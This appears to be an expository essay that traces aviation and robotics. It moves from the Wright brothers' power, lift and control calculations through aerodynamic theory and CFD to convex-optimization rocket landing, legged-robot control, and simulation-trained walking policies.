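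The engine produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 by the end of a minute, so the estimate of the power needed is slightly too high for the longest flight, which lasted 59 seconds. Propeller efficiency may explain the difference. Wind-tunnel tests of reproductions a century later found efficiencies of 75 to 82%, which would reduce the estimate to 11 or 12 horsepower.

The brothers thought that their propellers were about a third more efficient than those of their rivals, which would put the rivals' at about 50%. The formula gives the power the Flyer would have needed with worse wings, worse propellers or both:

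| Lift-to-drag ratio | Propeller efficiency | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 24.5 hp |
| 5 | 66% | 18.6 hp |
| 7 | 50% | 17.5 hp |
| 7 | 66% | 13.3 hp |

Better wings and propellers together helped as much as making the engine 1.85 times as powerful without adding weight. In practice, a bigger engine would have been heavier, so it would have helped less.

The formula also gives the most an engine can weigh per horsepower. Each horsepower can hold up 550 × (*L*/*D*) × η / *v* pounds, which is about 56 pounds for the Flyer and about 31 for the machine in the first row of the table. An engine that weighs more than this per horsepower cannot lift even itself, however large it is. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the first automobile engines weighed about 150 pounds per horsepower, and the 1901 Mercedes engine weighed 14 pounds per horsepower.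 An airplane with the Flyer's wings and propellers could not have flown at the Flyer's speed on the early engines, so lighter engines were necessary, but how light they had to be depended on the wings and propellers.

### More power, no controlled flight

Flight required more than a good engine, since the inventors with the best engines did not succeed first. Hiram Maxim built a steam-powered machine in England that weighed about 8,000 pounds. Lewis reports in *British Aircraft 1809-1914* that its two engines produced 360 horsepower. In 1894, with four people aboard, it lifted off its track at 40 miles an hour and broke the wooden rails that Maxim had installed to hold it down. Accounts differ on whether it then flew about 200 feet or came to a halt.

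Maxim's machine carried 22 pounds per horsepower, while the Flyer carried 62. At 40 miles an hour, Maxim's machine could therefore stay up if its lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by its propeller efficiency was only 2.4, less than half of what the Flyer needed. Maxim had enough power to compensate for poor aerodynamics, but he had no good way to steer. Clément Ader had a similar problem in France. His steam-powered machine skimmed the ground for 50 yards in 1890, and a larger one crashed in 1897. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, attributes the trouble to inadequate control.

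Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about five times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine. His assistant, Charles Manly, reported in March 1903 that it weighed 120 pounds and gave 52 horsepower, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*. The Wrights' engine weighed 141 pounds without oil or water, according to the aviation writer Philip Jarrett. Even with a lift-to-drag ratio of 5 and propellers that wasted half the power, Langley's engine could have kept about 1,600 pounds in the air at the Flyer's speed, more than twice the Flyer's weight.

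Langley's full-size machine, the Aerodrome, failed on its last attempt on December 8, 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley had flown small unmanned models in 1896 and then enlarged the design. The curator Peter Jakab told Smithsonian Magazine that Langley had not understood how much faster the loads on the structure would grow than its strength. The tail moved only up and down, and the rudder was in the middle of the body, where it had little effect. But the Aerodrome never got into steady flight, so its failure is stronger evidence about the structure than about the controls.

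A trial in 1914 came close to testing an old design with a newer engine. Pilots flew a modified Aerodrome, at one stage with an 80-horsepower engine, but none of them could turn it by more than a few degrees. Ten years earlier, the Wrights had circled their field four times with 18 horsepower. Other changes to the Aerodrome complicate the comparison, but extra power evidently did not make the Aerodrome easy to steer.

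In *The Wright Brothers*, the aeronautical engineer Culick (2003) considers the power problem practically solved by the time the Wrights began. They built their own engine, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had it running on a test stand six weeks after the brothers started designing it, though Orville later wrote that it gave less than half the power it should have. But Culick also thinks somebody else would have invented a successful airplane if the Wrights had not. That supports a weaker version of the engine analogy. Light engines may largely explain why airplanes arrived around the start of the twentieth century, but they do not explain who succeeded or how.

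### What the Wrights added

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines. Once someone had solved balancing and steering, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance." He was right about engines, but people did not yet know how to build adequate wings.

Inventors at the time calculated lift from the formula

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

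where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour and *C*, the lift coefficient, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the pressure on a flat plate that faces a wind of one mile an hour. The accepted value was 0.005. By calculation, the Wrights' 1901 glider should have lifted 240 pounds in a 17-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of three degrees. It could not lift its own 100 pounds.

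The brothers suspected several errors. Their wind gauge read about 15% too high. Since lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting this alone would reduce the predicted lift by a quarter. According to an editor's note to another Wright letter to Chanute, they also came to use 0.0033 for *k*, which reduces the predicted lift by another third. Together the two corrections halve it. Wilbur at first also blamed the lift coefficients of Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer whose tables they had used, but the brothers later concluded that his measurements were very good.

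The error in *k* mattered for power as well as lift. A wing that gives a third less lift than expected has to fly about 23% faster to carry the same weight, and at the same lift-to-drag ratio it needs 23% more power.

The Wrights built a small wind tunnel to get data they could trust. They tried about 200 wing shapes quickly, then measured nearly 50 of them systematically, at angles from zero to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees. They found that a square plate had more pressure on it at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted all earlier measurements and seemed so odd that they doubted it. If it was true, a weather vane made of two plates set at 80 degrees to each other should be unable to point straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate pushing it in that direction. They built one, and it behaved as they expected.

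The Wrights had hoped to borrow a propeller theory from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb, and the brothers lacked the means for a long series of trials. After months of argument they worked out their own theory, which treated the propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral so that they could apply their wind-tunnel tables to it. Kochersberger believes this was the first use of the method, though he notes that they were off by a factor of two.

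The theory let the Wright brothers estimate in advance how much power they would need. According to *1903 Wright Propellers*, Wilbur calculated that the airplane would need 90 pounds of thrust at 24 miles an hour. That takes 5.8 horsepower from the propellers, or 8.7 from the engine if the propellers are 66% efficient. The brothers had asked manufacturers for an eight-horsepower engine.

In Culick's view, their main advance was control about all three axes. A movable surface in front of the wings raised or lowered the nose. The pilot rolled the glider by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift. In 1901 Wilbur found that a turn begun this way could reverse itself. The wing with more lift also has more drag, so it falls behind and swings the nose away from the turn. The glider could turn reliably after the brothers added a fixed vertical tail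 in 1902, then made it movable and linked it to the twisting of the wings.

### Theory or experiment?

The Wrights designed their propellers from theory and their wings from systematic measurements, and they discovered the turning problem by flying. In each case they used arithmetic to connect what they measured to what they needed, more carefully than most of their rivals had. But they had no theory of flight in the modern sense, which caused them problems.

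An airplane is stable in pitch if its center of gravity is ahead of its neutral point, the point where the extra lift effectively acts when the nose rises. That lift then pushes the nose back down, but if the neutral point is ahead of the center of gravity, it pushes the nose up further. The 1903 Flyer's neutral point was ahead by about a quarter of the distance from the front of the wing to the back, according to figures in *A Retrospective* (Deters, Broughton and Selig, 2004). Kochersberger's tests put the margin at 17%, which is still large. The pilot had to correct the airplane constantly, a job computers do on some modern aircraft.

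Culick traces this to an equation that the Wrights and their rivals never wrote down, which sets the net turning force about the center of gravity to zero. Without it, they could not calculate whether a design would be stable. When the Wrights' airplane kept pitching up and down in 1904, they moved the engine backward, which made the problem worse. They then carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front instead. The mathematicians George Bryan and W. E. Williams published the first correct analysis of airplane stability around this time, but airplane builders did not know of it.

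The brothers made their airplane practical by trial and error. After a bad crash in July 1905, they enlarged the front control surface from about 53 to 83 square feet and moved it further forward. It was still unstable, but much easier to control, and in October Wilbur flew the airplane 24 miles in 39 minutes.

### The mathematics that came later

The theory of lift developed alongside the first airplanes but largely apart from them. Its central idea is circulation. Air moves faster over a lifting wing than under it, so the flow behaves like a uniform wind with a swirl around the wing added to it. In the first decade of the century, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia independently showed that for air of density ρ moving at speed *V*, the lift on each unit of wingspan is

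*L*′ = ρ*V*Γ,

where Γ, the circulation, measures the strength of the swirl. The equations for air without friction allow any value of Γ. Kutta chose the one for which the air leaves the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, a property of good wings that Lilienthal had already emphasized from his experiments. For a thin flat wing at a small angle α, in radians, this gives a lift coefficient of 2πα in modern units. Designers could now calculate lift from a wing's shape instead of measuring every shape in a tunnel.

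The same equations wrongly predict that a wing has no drag. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained why. The equations ignore friction, which matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, called the boundary layer. Outside that layer they work well. If the boundary layer breaks away from the surface, drag rises, lift falls and the wing stalls.

Prandtl's lifting-line theory, which he published at the end of the First World War, dealt with wings of limited span. Air flows around the wingtips from below to above and leaves swirls behind the wing, which tilt the lift slightly backward and so create drag. With *A* for the aspect ratio, the span divided by the average distance from front to back, the drag coefficient is

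*C*(drag) = *C*₀ + *C*(lift)² / (π*eA*),

where *C*₀ covers friction and other drag, and *e* is a correction factor that is often close to 1. The lift-to-drag ratio is highest when the two terms are equal, and its value is then ½√(π*eA*/*C*₀). Doubling the aspect ratio therefore improves the best lift-to-drag ratio by √2, or about 41%. The Wrights' 1902 glider had twice the aspect ratio of their earlier ones, and its lift-to-drag ratio rose by 40%, from 5 to 7. The match is partly luck, because they also changed the curve of the wings and the formula is for a single wing rather than a pair. But it shows what the theory added. The Wrights learned from measurements that long, narrow wings were better, and Prandtl's formula says by how much and why.

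Theory could also rule out bad ideas without a test. Some designers have argued that a control surface in front of the wings, like the Wrights', reduces drag because it carries part of the weight. Culick points out that a theorem by Prandtl's student Max Munk refutes this. For a given total lift, the drag from the swirls depends, to a good approximation, only on how the airplane looks from the front, so moving a surface forward or back barely changes it.

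*The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, 2023) covers later ideas that build on this work, including laminar-flow wings, which keep the boundary layer smooth for longer, and winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag from the swirls. This mathematics needed no computer and was theoretical insight in the strict sense. The first airplanes flew without it, but it made each later engine more useful.

### Computing the flow

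Computers let engineers apply the same theory to whole aircraft. Deters and colleagues did this for the Wright Flyer by dividing the surface of its two wings into 2,560 small panels and solving for the frictionless flow around them. Solving 2,560 equations by ordinary elimination takes about 5.6 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer of 2004 could do in seconds. The calculated lift agreed well with wind-tunnel tests of a full-size replica.

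The agreement held only while the air followed the surface of the wing. The calculation leaves out friction, so the computed wing never stalls, and the team had to estimate its behavior in a stall from published data on other wings. A computer a thousand times faster could use many more panels and solve the same equations more accurately, but it still could not predict a stall.

The full equations of airflow, the Navier–Stokes equations, include friction and date from the nineteenth century. They are hard to solve because turbulence fills much of the boundary layer with eddies of many sizes. By a standard rough estimate, the number of grid points needed to capture every eddy grows with the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its friction. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, which large airliners exceed, that is about 6 quadrillion points. Storing five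 values for each would take over 200 million gigabytes.

Most aircraft calculations avoid this by averaging the turbulence. If two components of the air's velocity are *u* = *U* + *u*′ and *v* = *V* + *v*′, where *U* and *V* are averages and *u*′ and *v*′ are fluctuations, then the average of *uv* is *UV* plus the average of *u*′*v*′. The equations contain products like this, so averaging leaves an extra term that depends on the eddies, and nobody has found an exact formula for it in terms of the averages. Engineers replace it with an approximate formula fitted to experiments, called a turbulence model. This approach is called RANS, for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes.

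Faster machines made RANS calculations for whole aircraft possible, and better numerical methods such as multigrid reduced the computing time they needed. Engineers can also save grid points by refining the grid only where the flow changes sharply. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from machines and how much from methods, since Grace's estimate of about half for algorithms covers physics simulations generally. Both kinds of improvement reduce only the numerical error. As the grid gets finer, the answer converges to the turbulence model's prediction, which may differ from the real airflow.

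NASA commissioned the *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014) from researchers in industry and universities to assess the prospects of computational fluid dynamics (CFD). It found that reliable use of CFD had remained "confined to a small but important region of the operating design space," because existing methods could not reliably predict turbulent flow that separates from the surface. The CFD 2030 Integration Committee (2021) still quoted this passage seven years later. The committee listed high-speed cruise and low-speed flight with moderate flap settings as the conditions where engineers had calibrated their methods, whereas certifying an airplane requires accurate results for every condition it may fly in. Spalart and Strelets (2019), in *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD*, also considered cruise fairly well under control, but still counted stall, landing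 gear and helicopters among the hard cases.

Faster computers were clearly not enough here, because the same turbulence models kept failing in the same conditions even as computing power grew enormously. Some researchers blame the slow progress partly on two decades of limited funding for these models, and they doubt that the models have reached their limit.

Computation can replace some of the missing theory. Scale-resolving methods calculate the larger eddies directly and model only the smaller ones. The 2014 roadmap called for a decision by about 2020 on whether to stop research on RANS models and rely on these methods instead. *Recommendations for Future Efforts in RANS Modeling and Simulation* argued that scale-resolving methods still required too much computation for industry and suggested ways to improve RANS models.

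As in a weather model, halving the grid spacing takes eight times as many points. Because the eddies change over time, the program also has to take time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. If computers double in speed every two years, each halving of the spacing takes eight years of hardware progress.

Graphics chips can compute airflow faster, but they arrived late in this field. Jeffrey Slotnick (2019) of Boeing reviewed the improvements that industry had found useful since 2014. He reported that graphics chips had given only a "taste" of what they might do, while scale-resolving simulation had become "(reasonably) affordable" in some industrial demonstrations. *CFD Vision 2030 Roadmap 2021 Report* (Chawner, Duque and colleagues, 2021) describes significant progress, but also many milestones behind schedule.

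Several companies have since released airflow programs for graphics chips. If such a program runs ten times faster, an engineer can make the grid spacing about 1.8 times finer or run ten cases instead of one in the same time. This makes scale-resolving simulation practical for more designs, particularly near stall, where RANS is weakest. The speedup is still far too small to resolve the smallest eddies next to an airliner's skin, so even these simulations usually need a model there.

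## Rockets, gliders and walking robots steered by equations

In model-based control, a computer uses explicit equations of a machine's motion to work out what the machine should do. Even good equations are of little use if the computer cannot solve them in time. An engineer can wait hours for an airflow calculation, but the computer on a landing rocket has to finish its calculation before the rocket reaches the ground.

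### The control loop

The equations describe how the machine's state *x* (its position, speed, orientation and so on) changes in response to the controls *u*, such as thrust or motor torque. Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization for Trajectory Generation*, set out the general problem, which in simplified form is to

minimize *J*(*x*, *u*) subject to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*),

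with limits on *x* and *u* and a given start and destination. The cost *J* might be the fuel used. Since the answer is a whole curve, the computer approximates it by values at a fixed number of time steps.

No machine follows its plan exactly. One remedy is to plan once and correct deviations with a simple rule that takes a few multiplications per step, such as *u* = *u*\* − *K*(*x* − *x*\*). Here *u* is the control command, *x* is the machine's state, the stars mark planned values, and *K* is a table of numbers that engineers calculate in advance. Another remedy is model predictive control, in which the computer measures the state, solves the whole optimization problem again, carries out only the first part of the new plan and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times a second.

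How far engineers can trust that optimization depends on whether the problem is convex. A problem is convex if a mixture of any two allowed choices is also allowed and the quantity being minimized is bowl-shaped. In that case, an answer that no small change can improve is the best one overall. For the convex problems used in rocket landing, engineers can calculate beforehand the maximum number of steps a solver will need, and if no solution exists, the solver can prove that. Nonconvex problems have no such general guarantees, and a solver may run for a long time and end with a poor answer or none.

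### Landing a rocket

The Apollo lunar landers used a formula that gives the path as a polynomial in time. Tech Briefs describes this method, which remained the standard for decades, as fast but suboptimal. The formula ignores limits such as the ground and the engine's maximum thrust, so the computer has to check each path afterwards and reject any that violates these limits. In practice this shrinks the region from which a lander can reach its target by a factor of ten or more, according to Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization*. A faster computer would not have helped, because it would have produced the same path sooner.

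To include the limits, engineers have to solve an optimization problem. With *r* for position, *m* for mass, *g* for gravity and *T* for the thrust, which has a direction as well as a size, the equations are

d²*r*/d*t*² = *g* + *T*/*m* and d*m*/d*t* = −α|*T*|,

where α says how much fuel each unit of thrust burns. The lander has to come to rest at the target having burned as little fuel as possible.

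The problem is difficult because a large rocket engine cannot run below a certain thrust once it has started. In one example by Blackmore and colleagues, thrust has to stay between 4,972 and 13,260 newtons. Thrusts of 10,000 newtons to the left and to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero, is not. The minimum thrust leaves a hole in the middle of the allowed set, which makes the problem nonconvex.

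Açikmeşe and Ploen (2007), in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, found a way around this. They added a variable Γ for the thrust the lander pays for in fuel, and allowed the actual thrust to be smaller:

|*T*| ≤ Γ, ρ₁ ≤ Γ ≤ ρ₂ and d*m*/d*t* = −αΓ,

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the minimum and maximum thrust. The thrust limits are now convex, because a lander that pays for 10,000 newtons may use any amount from zero to 10,000 in any direction. But the new problem seems to allow cheating. A real engine cannot burn fuel for 10,000 newtons and deliver 3,000.

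Açikmeşe and Ploen proved that the best solution to the new problem is also the best solution to the original one. The notes in *An Explainer* set out the proof, which uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from the 1950s about the best way to control a system over time. The theorem defines a vector λ that measures how much a small change in each component of the velocity would affect the best achievable result. In this problem, λ changes linearly with time and cannot be zero throughout, so it is zero at one instant at most. At every other instant, the best choice is to thrust as hard as Γ allows in the direction of λ, so |*T*| = Γ. The solution therefore obeys the original limits. No solution to the original problem can be better, because the new problem allows all of them. Researchers call this lossless convexification.

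In 2010, Blackmore and colleagues pointed out that the published theorem held only if the path stayed inside the allowed region without touching its limits, such as the minimum angle of approach. They extended the proof to paths that touch a limit once, which covered every Mars landing they had calculated.

Two further steps make the problem solvable. Dividing by the mass and using the logarithm of the mass as a variable removes the awkward term *T*/*m*, but requires a small approximation in the thrust limits. The computer also has to try different flight times and solve a new convex problem for each.

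The result was still too slow to use in flight. On a 2.4 GHz laptop, one of the 2010 examples took 14.3 seconds to solve. Its lander started 1,500 meters up, descending at 75 meters a second. After falling freely for that long, it would have been about 50 meters above the ground.

Spacecraft computers are also much slower than laptops because their electronics have to survive radiation. The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor that Malyuta and colleagues describe as 20-year-old technology. Spacecraft benefit from Moore's law late, so software had to make up much of the missing speed.

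### From a theorem to flight code

Part of the speedup came from code written for a single type of problem. A general solver has to work out the structure of each problem before solving it, but a lander solves the same problem every time with different numbers. CVXGEN, a tool by Mattingley and Boyd (2011), analyzes that structure once, on the ground, and generates a small C program to solve the problem. In a financial trading example, this cut the solving time from about 600 milliseconds to 0.2 milliseconds on the same computer. If computer speed doubled every two years, matching that 3,000-fold gain would take about 23 years.

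Most of that gain probably came from avoiding the overhead of CVX, the prototyping tool they used for comparison. In *Automated Custom Code Generation for Embedded, Real-time Second Order Cone Programming*, Dueri, Zhang and Açikmeşe compared custom code for the landing problem with their own efficient general solver. The custom code was about twice as fast on small problems but had almost no advantage at 2,000 variables, because the program became too long for the processor's fast memory.

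Their custom code steered a NASA test rocket on three flights. They believed this was the first time the safety of such a large vehicle had depended on convex optimization running on board. The rocket could travel more than 2.5 times as far sideways as before. The last flight of the campaign was in September 2013. According to JPL, the NASA laboratory where Açikmeşe and Ploen had developed the method, the rocket started out moving away from its target, and the computer had to find a path that crossed over itself.

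Lars Blackmore had by then moved from JPL to SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 booster has to slow to zero speed exactly as it touches down. If it stops too high, it starts to rise again, and the only option is to cut the engines and let it fall. In *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, Blackmore (2017) reports that the computer has a fraction of a second to find a path, and that SpaceX used CVXGEN to generate its flight code. The booster had to land within about 10 meters of its target on a ship, or 30 meters on land, at a time when Mars landings were still uncertain by kilometers.

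The 2007 theorem's influence on SpaceX is less clear. Blackmore calls landing on Earth "a very different problem", because Earth's atmosphere is 100 times as dense as that of Mars and the Mars equations leave out air resistance. The published version of CVXGEN handles only quadratic programs, a simpler class than the one the Mars method produces, so SpaceX must have changed either the formulation or the tool. Malyuta and colleagues, including Açikmeşe, only hypothesize that SpaceX's method is closely related to the Mars method.

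Engineers already had the equations of motion for rocket landing, and had known the best solution for a purely vertical descent since the 1960s. They lacked a three-dimensional formulation that a computer could reliably solve in a known time. Solver code fast enough for a flight computer came last. Faster processors also helped, but measuring how much would require running the 2013 code on older flight computers. Accurate landing also requires the rocket's position, which GPS can provide on Earth.

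The original theorem treats the lander as a point. A lander that must aim a camera at the ground also has to plan its rotation, and that problem is not convex. Engineers solve a convex approximation near a first guess, then repeat from the new answer. This works well but gives up some of the guarantees. NASA's solver for this problem had over 600,000 lines of code and took more than a second on its flight computer. Sprague (2024), in *Onboard decision-making record*, reports that a team at the University of Washington made it more than five times faster, with about a hundredth of the code. Like the linear programming solvers for graphics chips, the new solver avoids factoring matrices. NASA planned a flight test for 2025.

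### A glider that lands by stalling

A bird landing on a branch raises its body and wings so steeply that they stall, and the drag stops it within a short distance. In *Robust Post-Stall Perching with a Simple Fixed-Wing Glider Using LQR-Trees*, Moore, Cory and Tedrake (2014) tried to land this way with a small glider that had fixed wings, no propeller and one motor, which moved the tail. They used this simple design even though airflow calculations are least reliable in stalled flow, so the problem seems to need either a very powerful computer or a very sophisticated wing.

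They replaced the airflow equations with a crude model that treats each surface as a flat plate, with a force at right angles to it. If the plate meets the air at an angle α, the lift and drag coefficients are

*C*(lift) = 2 sin α cos α and *C*(drag) = 2 sin² α.

Turning the plate from 10 degrees to 90 raises its drag coefficient about 33-fold. But the tail becomes less effective as the glider slows, because the force on it falls with the square of the speed. Close to the perch, the glider can no longer correct a large error.

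The simple feedback rule works only near its planned path, so the team built a library of paths, each with its own table *K*, for different starting conditions. They calculated a funnel around each path, the region from which the rule should bring the glider to the perch. They added another path if some starting conditions lay outside every funnel.

To verify a funnel, one measures the glider's distance from the path by a function *V* and lets the funnel contain every state with *V* ≤ ρ(*t*). The glider cannot leave if *V* grows no faster than ρ at the edge, where *V* = ρ. Checking every point on the edge is impossible, but it is enough to find a polynomial *q* for which

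dρ/d*t* − d*V*/d*t* − *q*(ρ − *V*)

is a sum of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, and at the edge the last term is zero, so d*V*/d*t* cannot exceed dρ/d*t* there. A simple example of such a sum is *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*², which equals (*x* − *y*)² + *y*². Looking for a sum of squares is a convex problem, whereas deciding whether a general polynomial ever goes negative is extremely hard. The proof applies to a polynomial approximation of the flat-plate model, so it cannot guarantee that the real glider will land.

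In the experiment, the glider landed on its perch in 95% of 147 flights, over a wide range of launch speeds. It flew indoors, with cameras around the room tracking its position, so the result is little evidence that it could handle gusts of wind or find a perch by sight.

During the flight, the computer only has to choose a funnel and apply the stored rule. With seven state variables and one control, each correction takes about seven multiplications, so a faster computer would not have improved this part. It could have made the library unnecessary, since predictive control also landed the glider well from many starting points in simulation, but that approach would still have needed the flat-plate model and a good optimization method. The glider's hardware was simple and had been available for years, but there was no systematic way to control stalled flight over a wide range of conditions.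 The methods for building and verifying the library came last.

### Walking with little or no computation

Some machines walk with no computer at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Russ Tedrake*, Tedrake describes walkers with knees and swinging arms that stroll down a ramp powered only by gravity. The simplest version is a wheel without its rim, rolling downhill on its spokes. It gains the same energy from the slope at each step and loses a fixed fraction when the next spoke hits the ground. With *v* for the speed just after an impact,

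*v*²(next) = *c*² × (*v*² + *k*),

where *k* is the gain from the slope and *c* is the cosine of the angle between spokes. For eight spokes, *c*² is one half, so any error in *v*² halves at each step. The wheel settles into a steady pace without measuring anything.

Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, needed only slightly more computation for the one-legged hopping machines he built in the 1980s. He divided the control into three parts. The leg's thrust set the height of the hop, the hip kept the body upright while the foot was on the ground, and the position of the foot at landing controlled the speed. For speed *v*, desired speed *v*\* and time on the ground *t*, the foot should land ahead of the hip by

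*vt*/2 + *k*(*v* − *v*\*),

where *k* is a constant that he tuned. The first term keeps the speed constant, and the second puts the foot further forward if the machine is going too fast. At two meters a second with a fifth of a second on the ground, the first term is 20 centimeters.

Raibert's rules take only a few multiplications per hop, and a springy leg produces much of the hopping motion. The computers of the time were good enough, and the last thing needed was the discovery that balance could be this simple. But the machines got their power through hoses from equipment beside them, and the rules did not cover climbing over rubble or using arms.

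### Optimizing a whole body

For those tasks, engineers turned to optimization. A humanoid robot's equations of motion are complicated, but once the computer inserts the joints' current measured positions and speeds, the equations are linear in the remaining unknowns, which are the accelerations, the motor torques and the forces at the feet. The computer can then choose the best values by solving a convex quadratic program, with limits to keep the feet from slipping.

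Kuindersma, Permenter and Tedrake (2014), in *An Efficiently Solvable Quadratic Program for Stabilizing Dynamic Locomotion*, solved this problem about 1,000 times a second for a simulated version of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, with 34 degrees of freedom. Their custom solver first tries the limits that mattered a millisecond earlier, which usually still matter. Kuindersma and colleagues (2016) then described the full system on the real robot in *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot*. The system also used mixed-integer programs to choose where to step.

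Processor speed probably mattered more for the humanoid than for the glider or the hoppers. Engineers had known the equations of motion and quadratic programming for decades, but they couldn't solve the problem fast enough until they had both a faster processor and a custom solver. On a processor a hundred times slower, the same solver would have managed about ten updates a second, too few to keep a humanoid upright with this method.

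Tedrake says that controllers for robots such as Atlas and Honda's ASIMO use the motors to cancel the body's natural motion and impose a simpler one that is easier to analyze. The drawback was that none of these robots was very energy efficient, whereas the ramp walkers get most of their motion from physics.

Boston Dynamics' engineers calculated difficult movements such as backflips in advance because the optimization took a while, according to *Robotics* (Majumdar, 2023), a set of notes based partly on the company's talks. During the movement, the robot repeatedly solved a smaller problem covering only the next moments of motion. It started from a library of stored solutions and, if pushed, could change where a foot would land.

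### Better motors

Four-legged robots show most clearly that a good controller also needs suitable motors. *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control* (Di Carlo et al., 2018) treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by forces at its feet and ignores the mass of its legs. It also fixes the planned foot positions before each calculation, which makes the equations linear and the problem convex. Four feet with three force components each give 12 unknowns per time step, or 120 for a ten-step plan.

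The computer planned up to half a second ahead and updated the plan 20 to 30 times a second, solving each problem in under a millisecond. The solver therefore ran for at most about 3% of the time, so a processor 20 times slower could still have solved each problem before the next update. With the same settings, the robot could trot, bound and gallop, at up to three meters a second.

The plan is useful only if the legs produce the forces it specifies. Robots traditionally used small, fast motors with high gear ratios. A gear ratio of *N* multiplies a motor's torque at the leg by *N*, but multiplies its inertia there by *N*². The same motor therefore adds about 156 times as much inertia at a ratio of 100 as at a ratio of 8. A leg with this much inertia hits the ground hard, and friction in the gears makes it difficult to tell how much force the leg is applying.

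The Cheetah's designers used wide, high-torque motors with a gear ratio below ten. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* (Wensing et al., 2017) explains that this lets the computer control the force at the foot fairly accurately through the motor's current, without a force sensor, and that the leg yields on landing. Cheaper motors from model aircraft and drones later made similar designs affordable for small robots. This progress owed little to faster processors or to algorithms, so studies that divide credit between those two would miss it.

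For the Cheetah, the long-missing factor was light electric legs with good force control. MIT already had these in its earlier Cheetah robots, and the convex formulation came last. A faster onboard computer would not have supplied the legs or the formulation.

Even with good motors and a fast solver, these robots depended on what they could perceive and model. In 2023, Majumdar judged that Boston Dynamics' use of vision was still "relatively primitive", relying mostly on objects of known shape and on finding flat surfaces to step on. He also listed contact, such as a foot striking or sliding on the ground, among the hardest things to model. Learned control has the same problem, because engineers often train it in simulators that use similar equations.

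## Robots that learn from simulation and demonstration

In learned control, a neural network called a policy replaces the solver. It takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs the next motor commands. The policy learns to walk by practicing, and it needs far more practice than a real robot could withstand. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts the requirement at tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of continuous falling, wear and supervision. Nearly all researchers therefore train walking policies in a simulator and then copy them to the robot.

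### How a simulated robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once on a single graphics chip. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives each copy's speed, joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and returns a target position for every joint.

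The program then scores the result. The main part of the reward depends on how closely the robot's velocity *v* matches the commanded velocity *v*\*:

exp(−|*v*\* − *v*|² / 0.25).

This term equals 1 when the robot matches its target velocity exactly and falls to 0.37 when it is off by half a meter per second. Eight smaller terms reward long steps and correct turning, and penalize jerky movements, high motor torques and collisions.

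The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. The policy chooses its actions partly at random. After every copy has taken 24 steps, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage *A*, or how much better things went than expected, and adjusts the network to increase the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ)*A*),

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Actions that went well become more likely, but the formula gives no extra credit for raising a probability by more than 20% in one update. This keeps a lucky result from changing the policy too much.

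Training took less than 20 minutes and 1,500 updates, or about 147 million steps, which would be 34 days of practice for one robot. The copies started on easy ground. Those that crossed their patch moved to a harder one, with stairs of up to 20 centimeters, while those that covered less than half the commanded distance moved back.

A policy can adapt too closely to a simulator that is slightly wrong. To prevent this, the team varied the ground friction for each simulated robot, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. The real ANYmal then climbed stairs with the same policy, but the team limited the robot to 0.6 meters per second because its map of the ground was worse than the simulated one.

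### Four minutes of motor data

Randomness can't make up for every error in a simulator. ANYmal's motors drive its legs through springs, and nobody had an accurate model of how these motors respond. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) first trained one policy with an idealized motor and another with a detailed formula that they had spent over a week tuning. The real robot fell before completing one step with either policy.

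The team then recorded less than four minutes of data from the real motors and trained a small network to predict their torque. The new policy, trained with this network in the simulator, walked and followed speed commands with an average error of 0.14 meters per second, compared with 0.23 for the best existing controller. Another policy broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%. The learning algorithm processed about 250 million steps in roughly four hours on a desktop PC.

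Once trained, the policy needed 25 microseconds per decision on one processor thread, about 0.1% of the robot's onboard computing power. Earlier controllers based on explicit equations often needed a hundred times as much. Learned control moves nearly all the computation to training, where the size of the computer is limited only by budget.

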